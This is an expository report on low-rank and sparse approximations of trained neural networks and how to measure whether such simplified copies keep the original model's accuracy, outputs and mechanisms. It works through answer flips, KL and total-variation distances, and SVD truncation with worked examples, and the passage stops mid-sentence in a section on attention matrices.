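# Low-rank and sparse approximations of trained neural networks: what they preserve of the original model

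## What a simplified copy of a network is and what it is used for

A trained neural network is a chain of matrix multiplications with simple nonlinear functions in between. The matrices hold the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A simplified copy keeps this chain but replaces some of the trained matrices with simpler ones. Engineers build such copies to save memory and computing time. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, build them because simpler matrices are easier to examine. They often use the copy to draw conclusions about the original network. Those conclusions hold only if the copy still does what the original does, and some also require the copy to do it in the same way.

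From here on, "the original model" means the trained network before simplification, and "a surrogate" means a copy of it with one or more matrices replaced by simpler ones.

### From one layer to a transformer

A layer takes a list of numbers $x$ (a vector), multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ and applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each number in the result, so that $y = g(Wx)$. Each row of $W$ produces one number of $Wx$, a weighted sum of the inputs. A common choice of $g$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of layers could do no more than one layer, because their weight matrices would multiply out to a single matrix.

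Most current language models are transformers, which have several kinds of weight matrix in each layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts in the order of the computation. The model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, that vector has 768 entries. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and stresses how linear it is, since every layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its output back through another.

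Attention is the part that moves information from one position in the text to another. An attention layer contains several attention heads side by side, each with four matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ determine how much position $i$ draws on an earlier position $j$ (or on itself), through the score

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $d_h$ is the attention head's own, much smaller, dimension. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what moves: the attention head adds $\sum_j a_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the stream at position $i$.

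The MLP (multilayer perceptron) follows attention and applies two matrices, with a nonlinearity between them, to each position separately. The up projection $W_{\text{in}}$ widens the vector, typically fourfold, the nonlinearity $g$ acts on each resulting neuron, and the down projection $W_{\text{out}}$ returns the result to the width of the stream, giving $W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} x)$. In modern models, a normalisation step precedes both the attention block and the MLP. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Because the divisor depends on the vector, no fixed matrix reproduces the step exactly, and a change that a surrogate makes early on can grow or shrink as it passes through the normalisation.

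At the top, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the last state of the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

If a network assigns logits of 2, 1 and 0 to three tokens, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a surrogate produces logits of 1.4, 1.5 and 0, no logit differs from the original by more than 0.6, but the probabilities are now about 0.43, 0.47 and 0.10, and the second token is the most likely.

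An image classifier similarly ends with a layer that gives one score per class. In both kinds of network, this last layer is usually called the head. Attention heads are unrelated, and this report always uses their full name.

### Few directions or few entries

A surrogate simplifies a weight operator, which is a linear map inside the network given by one weight matrix or by a product of matrices that act together. In an attention head, no nonlinearity separates $W_V$ and $W_O$, so $W_O W_V$ is one operator. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, used to compute the attention scores, is another. Multiplying these products out is useful for analysis, but Elhage and colleagues note that it would be a very inefficient way to run a model. In the MLP, a nonlinearity separates the two projections, so each is a separate operator.

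In GPT-2 small, an attention head's $W_O W_V$ is a 768 by 768 matrix, but its rank, the number of independent directions it can carry, is at most 64 because $W_V$ first maps the input to 64 numbers. Reducing the matrix to rank 64 therefore changes nothing. Its low rank follows from the architecture and is present before training.

The first kind of simplification replaces a matrix with one of lower rank. A matrix of rank 2 works like a recording studio in which an engineer mixes hundreds of microphones down to two tracks, then feeds both tracks to each of hundreds of loudspeakers at different volumes. Each loudspeaker still receives something from each microphone, but only through the two tracks. Truncated SVD (singular value decomposition) produces a matrix of rank $r$ by keeping the $r$ directions that the original matrix stretches most. A rank-10 version of a 768 by 768 matrix takes $2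 \times 768 \times 10 = 15{,}360$ numbers, under 3 percent of the original count.

Top-k pruning keeps only the $k$ weights with the largest absolute values among those connecting inputs directly to outputs, and sets the rest to zero. The resulting matrix has few nonzero entries but may still have high rank.

The two methods suit different matrices, as a pair of tiny examples makes plain:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

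Both rows of $A$ are multiples of $(2, 1)$, so a rank-one approximation can reproduce it exactly. Pruning $A$ to its largest entry does badly, because the result maps $(1,1)$ to $(4,0)$ instead of $(6,3)$. $B$ has only two nonzero entries, so a sparse approximation that keeps both reproduces it exactly. Any rank-one approximation of $B$ does badly, because it sends some input direction to zero, while $B$ stretches every direction equally.

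A weight's size within the matrix only partly determines its importance, since a large weight has little effect if its input is nearly always zero. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses the weights alone to score every possible connection between the attention heads, MLP neurons and embedding matrices of seven language models. The scores describe the connections that the weights permit, not how much the model uses them. Measuring that use requires running inputs through the model. Many simplification methods do this with a sample known as calibration data, and use the results to decide what to keep. According to *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025), earlier work had looked separately at the length, source, amount and language of such samples, and their composition has a large effect on which capabilities survive. A surrogate that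 relies on calibration data therefore depends on the choice of inputs as well as on the original model.

Simplifying a network usually lowers its performance, and people who build surrogates often try to recover the loss. The smallest repair is head retraining, which fits a new last layer to the surrogate's features and keeps all other weights fixed. The new head can weigh the surviving features differently, but it cannot restore information that no longer reaches it. Fine-tuning after compression goes further and adjusts weights inside the network. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) contrasts SVD-LLM, which relies on fine-tuning after truncation, with its own method, which leaves the weights unchanged after truncation. For fairness, the paper's main comparisons use rival methods without fine-tuning.

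### Three uses, three standards

People most often build a surrogate to get a model that takes less compute to run and does the task nearly as well as the original. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that removing scattered individual weights often brings no practical speed-up without special compilers or hardware, because graphics processors work on whole blocks of numbers at once. Removing whole neurons or attention heads speeds up the model more reliably.

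Another reason to simplify a network is to make it easy enough to read. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets and plotted the queries and keys of one attention layer along two singular directions. The points were ordered by nesting depth, which suggested how the model might find the bracket it had to close. A plot like this succeeds if a person can follow it, regardless of speed, and it can be a useful source of hypotheses even when it leaves out a good deal.

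Problems arise in the third use, when researchers treat the surrogate as evidence about the original. Friedman and colleagues note that researchers replace the model with a "simplified proxy", interpret the proxy, and assume that it is faithful. To check this assumption, they ran the proxies as models. They took the leading singular directions of the queries and keys from 1,000 training sequences and projected all queries and keys onto them, which amounts to giving $W_Q$ and $W_K$ a lower rank. The proxies matched the original well on familiar kinds of sequence and less well on unfamiliar ones. In one test, another simplified version, which forced all attention onto a single position, did slightly better than the original. An engineer would welcome that improvement, but for someone predicting what the original will do, it is the same kind of error as a drop in performance.

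### Right answers, the same answers, the same method

Suppose a railway clerk works out fares from a table of distances and gets 90 out of 100 test journeys right. One stand-in also gets 90 right but makes its ten mistakes on different journeys, so it agrees with the clerk on only 80 fares. A second stand-in gives the clerk's fare on all 100 journeys, including the wrong ones, but copies the fares from a notebook of old tickets. The test journeys don't reveal this difference, but a journey missing from the notebook would. A third uses the clerk's own table with the distances rounded, and nearly always reaches the same fare by the same method.

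The first stand-in preserves task accuracy, the share of right answers. The second also has output faithfulness, meaning that its outputs agree with the original's on each input in a stated set. Only the third comes close to mechanistic faithfulness, which means producing the same outputs in the same way. A stand-in that gives the original's answer to every test question has the same accuracy on those questions, but one with the same accuracy can still give different answers. In the first stand-in, 20 percent of the answers flipped, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, so accuracy stayed the same.

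For many prediction tasks, numerous models have nearly identical accuracy but rely on different features, and they can often disagree about individual cases. Vidal and Ferry discuss this as the Rashomon effect. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, observe that even two models with similar outputs may have dissimilar internal activations. If the outputs differ, however, the activations must differ at some layer, unless the last layer accounts for the whole difference, which can happen when the head has been retrained. Klabunde and colleagues also warn that high agreement may only mean that the inputs were easy. Claims of output faithfulness therefore always need to specify the set of inputs.

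*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note that Olah describes as very preliminary, uses sorting algorithms to explain how systems can produce the same outputs by different mechanisms. Many algorithms sort lists correctly, so even if two programs gave identical outputs on every possible input, they might not use the same method.

Vidal and Ferry cite methods that find the stable neurons of a ReLU network and use them to simplify it without changing any prediction. Truncated SVD and top-k pruning do not guarantee this in general, so the agreement between the surrogates they produce and the original network has to be measured.

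### Copies made from the weights and models trained to imitate

In much of the literature "surrogate" means something different: a new model, often a decision tree, a list of rules or a sparse linear model, that someone trains to reproduce the outputs of a complicated one. Vidal and Ferry write the task as

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g, h) + \lambda R(g),$$

where $h$ is the complicated model, $L$ measures how far the imitation $g$ departs from it, $R$ penalises complexity and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. The imitation may come from a class of models $\mathcal{G}$ that has nothing structural in common with $h$, whereas pruning simplifies a model within its own class. A decision tree that reproduces a transformer's outputs has no attention heads, so it cannot show what any attention head does.

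Knowledge distillation, in which a smaller "student" network learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", is also a form of imitation, and its results give a reason to distinguish the three kinds of preservation. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) separated fidelity, the match with the teacher's predictions, from generalization, the student's performance on unseen data. It pointed to cases in which a student fails to match a teacher of the same design and generalizes better as a result. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. The smaller students improved by up to 10 percent on average. On the mathematical tasks, however, the correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher was statistically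 insignificant, and accurate students did not always reproduce the teacher's reasoning steps. The finding about reasoning steps relies on BLEU, a score for overlap in wording, which is a crude measure of written reasoning and does not directly measure the underlying computation.

*Circuit Tracing* uses an intermediate case, a "replacement model" that keeps part of a language model and swaps its MLPs for more readable components trained to approximate them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a toy model in which such components misrepresented a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts with the same behaviour.

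A surrogate made from the original's own weights is more plausibly using the same mechanism as the original than any of these, because it has the same layers in the same order, the same nonlinearities, and only directions or entries that come from the original. This does not prove that the mechanism is shared. Once some directions or entries are removed, the output may depend mostly on a path that played a minor part in the original. If the head is then retrained to repair the surrogate, it is a newly trained component, which makes the surrogate slightly closer to a model trained to imitate the original.

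### The order of work

Before simplifying a network, researchers should choose the test inputs, the measure of agreement and the result that would count as failure, and record the original model's outputs on those inputs. Someone who chooses the test after seeing the simplified copy can nearly always find one that it passes. The test inputs also have to be kept out of the data used for calibration and any repair, or the copy will look better than it is.

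Then one approximates the chosen operators and runs the test to measure the damage. If one then repairs the copy, one runs the same test again on the same inputs. Both measurements matter because a repair such as a new head can raise accuracy while moving individual answers further from the original model's, and a single measurement at the end would hide this.

The last step is to state a claim, which should go no further than the test did. Comparing outputs can support the claim that, on the tested inputs, a copy with rank-10 operators in layer 5 picks the same next token as the original at 98 percent of positions. That agreement does not establish that layer 5 of the original uses only ten directions, which is a claim about mechanism.

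## Measuring how closely the copy follows the original

Choosing the test before building the surrogate makes a poor surrogate less likely to pass by luck. Five collections of text and four measures of agreement give 20 possible tests. If a poor surrogate has a 10 percent chance of passing each one, and the results are independent, it will pass at least one with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88 percent. Real results are correlated, so the true probability is lower, but reporting only the best of the 20 still makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

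In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) registered five predictions before generating the programming texts used to test them. Only two held for all eight models. One of those two was easy to meet because it allowed a ratio anywhere from 0.76 to 1.29, and Felicio points out that the observed range, 0.98 to 1.05, is more informative. In a later test, ten of twelve runs in one number format produced unusable outputs, and Felicio excluded them under a rule registered in advance.

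### Accuracy and answer flips

Suppose the original model and a surrogate answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 700 right:

| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 620 | 80 |
| Original wrong | 80 | 220 |

The change in accuracy is the difference between the two off-diagonal numbers, $80 - 80 = 0$. The rate of answer flips is their sum divided by the total number of questions, $(80 + 80)/1000 = 16$ percent. Someone who looks only at accuracy would miss these flips, in which the surrogate gets a question wrong that the original got right, or the reverse.

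The measured difference of zero is also uncertain. If each of the 160 changed questions was equally likely to favor the original or the copy, the difference in accuracy would typically vary by about $\sqrt{160} \approx 13$ questions, or 1.3 percentage points, between sets of 1,000 questions.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) shows that a compressed language model can keep nearly the same accuracy as the original while getting different questions right. Most of the compressed copies were quantized, meaning that they store numbers in fewer bits. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy mostly changed by less than 2 percentage points, but every scheme except the mildest flipped many answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, up to 13.6 percent. The clearest case is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which one model and its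 8-bit copy both scored 69.522 percent. Between the two, 12.4 percent of the answers flipped, so about 6.2 percent must have changed from right to wrong and the same share from wrong to right.

Three of their methods remove parts of the network and are closer to the surrogates in this report. Wanda prunes individual weights, SliceGPT deletes rows and columns of the weight matrices, and the third drops whole layers from the end. As they pruned more weights from Llama 2 13B with Wanda, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, barely changed, while flips rose steadily.

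Changes from right to wrong roughly balance changes from wrong to right, even though a right answer on a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones and a wrong answer can change to only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. A small disturbance more easily overturns a narrow margin, and on MMLU the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's average margin was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Its 4-bit copy changed 5.0 percent of the right answers and 13.2 percent of the wrong ones. Since the original was right on 63 percent of the questions, these were about 3.2 and 4.9 percent of all answers. About half of the changed wrong answers became right, where chance would give a third, so roughly 2.5 percent of all answers went from wrong to right, compared with 3.2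 percent from right to wrong.

The flip rate leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, and counting those would raise the multiple-choice figures by roughly 20 to 40 percent of their value. The highest possible rate also depends on the models' accuracy. If both models are right on 95 percent of the questions, at most 10 percent of the answers can flip, so a low rate on an easy exam is weak evidence that the copy follows the original closely. The same 4-bit scheme flipped 5.7 to 10.9 percent of answers on MMLU, depending on the model, but only 3.8 to 6.7 percent on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense.

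Perplexity, the usual score for a language model on plain text, can hide changes in the same way. It is $e$ raised to the average negative log probability the model gives to the actual next token, so gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. Dutta and colleagues added random noise to a model's log probabilities. The perplexity stayed at 5.70, while the share of tokens the model would have predicted correctly fell from 61 to 43 percent at a medium noise level. They offer the noise only as an analogy for compression.

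### Distances between predicted probabilities

Answer flips need questions with known answers. A finer comparison needs only text, because a language model predicts a next token at every position. Both models read the same text up to position $t$, a procedure called teacher forcing, and the original gives each token $v$ in the vocabulary a probability $p_t(v)$ while the surrogate gives it $q_t(v)$. Two standard distances at that position are

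$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\,\bigl[\log p_t(v) - \log q_t(v)\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{TV}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v \left|p_t(v) - q_t(v)\right|.$$

Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others when the surrogate replaces the original, and lies between 0 and 1. KL divergence is the average amount by which the original's log probability for a token exceeds the surrogate's, weighted by the original's probability for that token. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, has no upper limit, and is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Swapping the two models generally gives a different KL divergence, so a report should state the direction. Reports quote the average of each measure over all positions. A third measure, token flips, is the share of positions at which the most probable token changes.

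The three-token example from the first section illustrates all three measures at a single position, where the probabilities went from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.43, 0.47 and 0.10. The first token lost 0.24 and the other two gained it, so the total variation is 0.24. The KL divergence is 0.124 nats, and the position counts as a token flip because the second token is now the most likely.

Many models compute logits in a 16-bit format so coarse that the two leading tokens can tie exactly. Felicio found such ties at 0.15 to 6.2 percent of positions, depending on the model and text. When a perturbation is tiny, most flips are broken ties. Computing the last layer in 32-bit precision avoids this problem.

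### Why flips grow with the square root of KL

Suppose the surrogate's logits in that example had moved only half as far from the original's 2, 1 and 0, to 1.7, 1.25 and 0. Total variation would then be 0.12, half of what it was, but KL would be 0.030, about a quarter. The reason is that KL reaches its minimum, zero, when the surrogate matches the original, and close to a minimum a smooth function grows with the square of the distance. For a small logit change $\Delta z$, KL at one position is approximately half the variance of $\Delta z$ under the original's probabilities. (The Fisher term, which some methods use to choose singular directions, comes from the same expansion.)

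Flips grow in proportion to the distance itself. A flip happens when the surrogate narrows the gap between the two leading logits by more than the size of the gap. Suppose 2 percent of positions have a gap below 0.1, and the surrogate shifts every gap by 0.1, up or down with equal probability. Half of those positions flip, which is 1 percent of the total. If the shift doubles to 0.2 and the gaps are evenly spread near zero, 4 percent of positions have a gap below 0.2 and 2 percent flip. Doubling the shift also quadruples KL, so flips grow with the square root of KL.

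Felicio tested the argument on 802 altered copies of 19 open models, using five collections of text. The copies came from nine kinds of perturbation: rounding the weights, two quantization methods that use calibration data, three ways of pruning weights, quantizing the stored attention keys and values, removing layers, and adding random noise to the weights. For one model on one text, flips did grow roughly as the square root of KL, and the results for all nine kinds lay close to a single curve.

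Total variation tracked the rate of token flips directly, without a fitted curve. Token flips divided by total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95 percent of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. A copy with a total variation of 0.04 therefore changes the leading token at about 4 percent of positions. This relationship is empirical, and the provable limit on flips is much looser. A flip at a position requires a total variation of at least half the original's margin there (at least 0.21 in the three-token example, where the margin is 0.42). The typical copy had 16 percent of the flips that this limit permits.

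Comparing average KL across different texts can mislead, because flips scale with the square root of KL at each position, not with the average KL. If every position in one text has a KL of 0.01, while a tenth of the positions in another have 0.1 and the rest have zero, both texts average 0.01. But the square root averages 0.1 on the first text and 0.032 on the second, so the first has about three times as many flips. Ordinary prose is closer to the first text, and mathematical solutions are closer to the second, since most of their tokens are nearly certain and the divergence is concentrated in a few.

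Felicio then took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10 percent and checked whether each measure ranked them correctly. Within one model and one text, KL misordered only 0.2 percent of pairs. When both the model and the text differed, as they often do between two published reports, KL misordered 10.8 percent and total variation 1.3 percent. KL is therefore reliable for ordering several ranks of the same surrogate on the same text, but not for comparing the result with a KL figure from someone else's paper.

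The regularities weaken on code. For the eight models in the first registered test, the ratio of flips to total variation stayed near one on code, but KL no longer gave the same curve for different kinds of compression. In the second test, on three models from outside the main study, the ratio on code fell below the registered floor of 0.99 for two models, to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite.

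None of the nine kinds of perturbation is SVD truncation, and none includes a retrained head, which is a larger gap for this report. Felicio attributes the ratio near one to ordinary compression disturbing logits much as random noise would, and finds that layer removal partly departs from this pattern. Truncated SVD deletes whole directions, so it might also depart from the pattern. Counting token flips directly takes no more computation than calculating a divergence, so there is no reason to rely on the conversion when both models are available.

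A flip rate also doesn't measure how the flips affect accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma 3 4B that had the same KL on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate. The copy pruned by absolute weight size lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the copy pruned with Wanda gained 4.8.

### What next-token measures miss in long answers

Under teacher forcing, the surrogate predicts each token from the original's text, even after the two have disagreed. In use, it continues from its own output, so one changed token can change the rest of the answer. If 2 percent of tokens flip, independently of each other, the chance that a 200-token answer contains no flip is $0.98^{200}$, or under 2 percent. Felicio found that disagreements cluster, which leaves more answers unchanged than this calculation suggests. Even so, a surrogate that agrees with the original at 98 percent of positions can word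 most long answers differently. Many of those answers are still correct, but the agreement rate gives little indication of how many.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, measured the effect of pruning on whole answers by sampling hundreds per problem. They distinguish the share of attempts that succeed from coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. Coverage can be much higher than the success rate. If a model solves a problem with probability $s$ per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-s)^k$, which is 97 percent for $s = 0.3$ and $k = 10$.

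One of their tests used 28 programming problems that the original, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had solved in every sample. They split the problems into halves by the length of the original's answers, then removed 30 percent of the channels in the model's MLPs. On the half with shorter answers, the pruned model succeeded in 65.0 percent of attempts. On the half with longer answers, it succeeded in 29.9 percent, although it still solved all 14 problems at least once. Very few of the failures came from hitting the length limit, which only 2 percent of the outputs reached. At least two thirds of the outputs in that half finished within the limit but were wrong.

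This was structured pruning, which removes whole channels, so the numbers don't apply to top-k pruning of single weights. The split was also small, and the longer answers included code and explanations, so length may be a proxy for other kinds of difficulty. But the original solved every problem in both halves, so its accuracy couldn't predict which problems the pruned copy would fail.

Coverage, like accuracy, can hide gains and losses that offset each other. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into many "experts" and uses a few of them for each token. After Song and Zheng removed 80 percent of the experts, coverage on one mathematics set rose from 226 to 235 of 272 problems. The pruned model had lost 14 problems and gained 23, a total of 37 changes. Differences in grading make this comparison less clean than the programming one, but the net gain of nine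 clearly understates how much changed.

A test that uses sampled answers must also compare the original with itself. If the original solves a problem in 70 percent of attempts, two of its answers will differ in correctness $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42$ percent of the time. Counting such differences as flips would attribute the original's randomness to the surrogate. Comparing success rates on each problem, over many samples from each model, avoids this.

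### Confidence and explanations

A surrogate can also keep all of the original's answers but assign them different probabilities. In the three-token example with logits of 1.7, 1.25 and 0, the first token is still the most likely, but its probability has dropped from 0.67 to 0.55. This change affects total variation and KL divergence but not the number of flips.

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, looked for such effects by removing up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five language models. Removing up to eight layers lowered accuracy by less than 6 percentage points in most cases across eight datasets. They also measured calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90 percent confident on 100 answers and gets 80 of them right, its calibration error on that group is 10 points. Calibration worsened in 31 of the 40 combinations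 of model and dataset, often without a matching fall in accuracy, but the two Qwen models became better calibrated on sentiment tasks. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that this happened because confidence and accuracy fell together, in which case the lower calibration error would not reflect a better model.

They also examined explanations from LIME and Kernel SHAP, two methods that score how much each word of the input contributed to a prediction. To check the scores, they deleted the top-scoring words and measured how far the model's confidence dropped. Explanations of the pruned models did worse on checks like this than explanations of the originals in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and method. They call this a loss of faithfulness, but here faithfulness means how accurately an explanation describes the model it explains, not how closely the pruned model follows the original.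 Part of the decline may be an artefact, because confidence has less room to drop in a model that is less confident to begin with.

Tropeano and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that is more directly relevant to surrogates. They listed the top-scoring words for the original and for each pruned copy, then counted how many words the two lists shared. In most combinations, the overlap shrank as they removed more layers. The copies apparently relied on somewhat different parts of the input, even where accuracy held up. However, word scores are only a rough guide to what a model uses, and they don't show how it computes its output.

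### Faithful to the model or to the task

All these measures treat the original as the standard, even when it is wrong. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows how much matching a model can differ from doing its task well. Eshbaugh trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model is a surrogate in the other sense, a new model trained to imitate. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation that a model's predictions account for, where 1 is perfect.

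| Model | Compared with | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear imitation | The network's predictions | 0.92 |
| Neural network | Actual costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the costs | Actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear imitation | Actual costs | 0.67 |

The imitation followed the network closely but predicted costs worse than a linear model trained without the network. Eshbaugh's explanation is that the network's advantage lay in the behaviour the imitation missed. That explains why the imitation scores below the network's 0.87, but probably not why it scores below the linear model's 0.78. If the network had predicted the average cost correctly for every kind of customer, the best linear fit to its predictions would also have been the best linear fit to the costs. The rest of the shortfall must come from the network's own errors, which the imitation copied, or from details of the fitting.

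The experiments cover only small networks that predict a single number, so they don't show how large the gap would be in language models, though the distinction between the two figures still applies. The 0.92 is the relevant figure for predicting what the network will output. For replacing the network with a model that needs less compute, the relevant figure is 0.67, which is poor.

### What to compare the number with

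An answer-flip rate such as 16 percent can first be compared with chance. If two models each answered 70 percent of questions correctly and their errors were unrelated, they would show flips on 42 percent of questions, so 16 percent is well below chance.

That standard is easy to meet, however, because some questions are hard for every model and errors are never completely unrelated. A better comparison is a second network with the same design and training data but a different random starting point. Felicio notes that researchers call the disagreement caused by retraining "churn". If, hypothetically, the retrained network changes 15 percent of the original's answers, a surrogate that changes 16 percent follows the original no more closely than a network that shares none of its trained weights. Findings from the surrogate's outputs may then be true of networks trained on this data in general,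 but there is no evidence that they capture anything particular to the original. If the surrogate changes only 3 percent, it has clearly kept something that retraining does not reproduce.

Training a large language model a second time is usually too expensive. Researchers can use a different model of similar accuracy as the baseline instead, but this sets an easier standard for the copy to meet, because models with different designs and training data will probably disagree more than two models trained the same way.

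The other measure is whether the surrogate repeats the original's errors. Two models can agree on right answers because both have learned the task, but that makes it harder to explain why they would give the same wrong answer. In the table of 1,000 questions, both models were wrong on 220. If these were four-option questions and the surrogate picked among the three wrong options at random, it would match the original's choice on about 73. A match on 190 would be strong evidence that the surrogate follows this particular model.

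Dutta and colleagues' MMLU results allow this test for quantized copies. Across three Llama 2 chat models and five quantization schemes, the copies changed 7.2 to 24.5 percent of the original's wrong answers, so they repeated about 76 to 93 percent of its errors exactly. Some wrong options are likely to mislead any model, so the random baseline of one third is too low and overstates how closely the copies follow the original. A fairer baseline is how often the independently trained network picks the original's wrong option on the same questions.

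## Truncating a weight matrix by singular value decomposition

Every matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns has a singular value decomposition (SVD),

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

The input directions $v_i$ are unit vectors perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions $u_i$. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$ are the factors by which $W$ stretches its input directions. The output $Wx$ is the sum of the $u_i$, each multiplied by $\sigma_i$ and by the component of $x$ along $v_i$. In the recording studio of the first section, each term of the decomposition is one track, with microphone levels $v_i$, loudspeaker levels $u_i$, and volume $\sigma_i$.

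Truncation to rank $r$ keeps the $r$ loudest tracks and drops the rest:

$$W_r = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

A 2 by 2 matrix is small enough to work through by hand:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared singular values of $W$ are the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which are 45 and 5. The input direction for 45 is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and the one for 5 is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Keeping only the larger gives

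$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries of $W$ add up to 50, the same as the squared singular values, so $W_1$ keeps 45/50, or 90 percent, of the squared norm. How well it reproduces the outputs depends on the input:

| Input | Output of $W$ | Output of $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | $(3, 9)$ | $(3, 9)$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | $(3, 4)$ | $(1.5, 4.5)$ |
| $(1, -1)$ | $(3, -1)$ | $(0, 0)$ |

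### What the Eckart-Young theorem guarantees

By the Eckart-Young theorem, no matrix of rank $r$ or lower is closer to $W$ than $W_r$ is. Closeness here means the Frobenius norm of the difference, the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries, and the smallest possible error is

$$\|W - W_r\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i>r} \sigma_i^2}.$$

In the example, truncation changes the four entries by 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The squares of these changes add up to 5, which is the square of the dropped singular value.

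The formula does not depend on the layer's inputs. If inputs were spread evenly in all directions, the average squared output error would be proportional to the squared error in the entries, so the rank-$r$ matrix that minimises one would also minimise the other. The inputs to a trained layer are rarely spread this way. If nearly all of them lay along $(1,-1)$, $W_1$ would output almost nothing, while the part it discards, with only 10 percent of the squared norm, would reproduce the layer almost exactly. *A3* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that minimising the error in a layer's output gives better compressed models than minimising the error in its weights. Minimising output error requires calibration data, which the next section covers.

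A second property of the SVD limits the length of the output error for each input to $\sigma_{r+1}$ times the length of the input. The input $(1,-1)$ reaches this limit, since the lost output $(3,-1)$ has length $\sqrt{10} = \sqrt5 \times \sqrt2$. The limit is therefore useful only when the first dropped singular value is small. It also applies only to one layer's output. Nonlinearities and later layers can shrink or enlarge the error, so neither the limit nor the theorem implies anything about the network's loss.

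### How much storage a lower rank saves

Storing $W_r$ as two thin matrices, $U_r\Sigma_r$ ($m \times r$) and $V_r^\top$ ($r \times n$), takes $r(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix the two counts are equal at $r = 2048$, so truncation saves no storage until it has dropped more than half of the directions. Saving even 20 percent requires a rank of about 1,638, which drops 60 percent of them.

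The gain in speed is smaller still, because two matrix multiplications replace one. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) found that its factorised language models ran faster than the originals only on large batches.

Researchers who want a surrogate model to study don't need the truncation to save memory. They can multiply the two factors back into a full-size matrix and run the model as before, so they can choose a rank of 3,000 out of 4,096, which would be pointless for saving memory.

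### Separate matrices or their product

One can truncate an attention head's query and key matrices separately or truncate their product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which alone determines the scores, and the results can differ completely. Take a tiny attention head with

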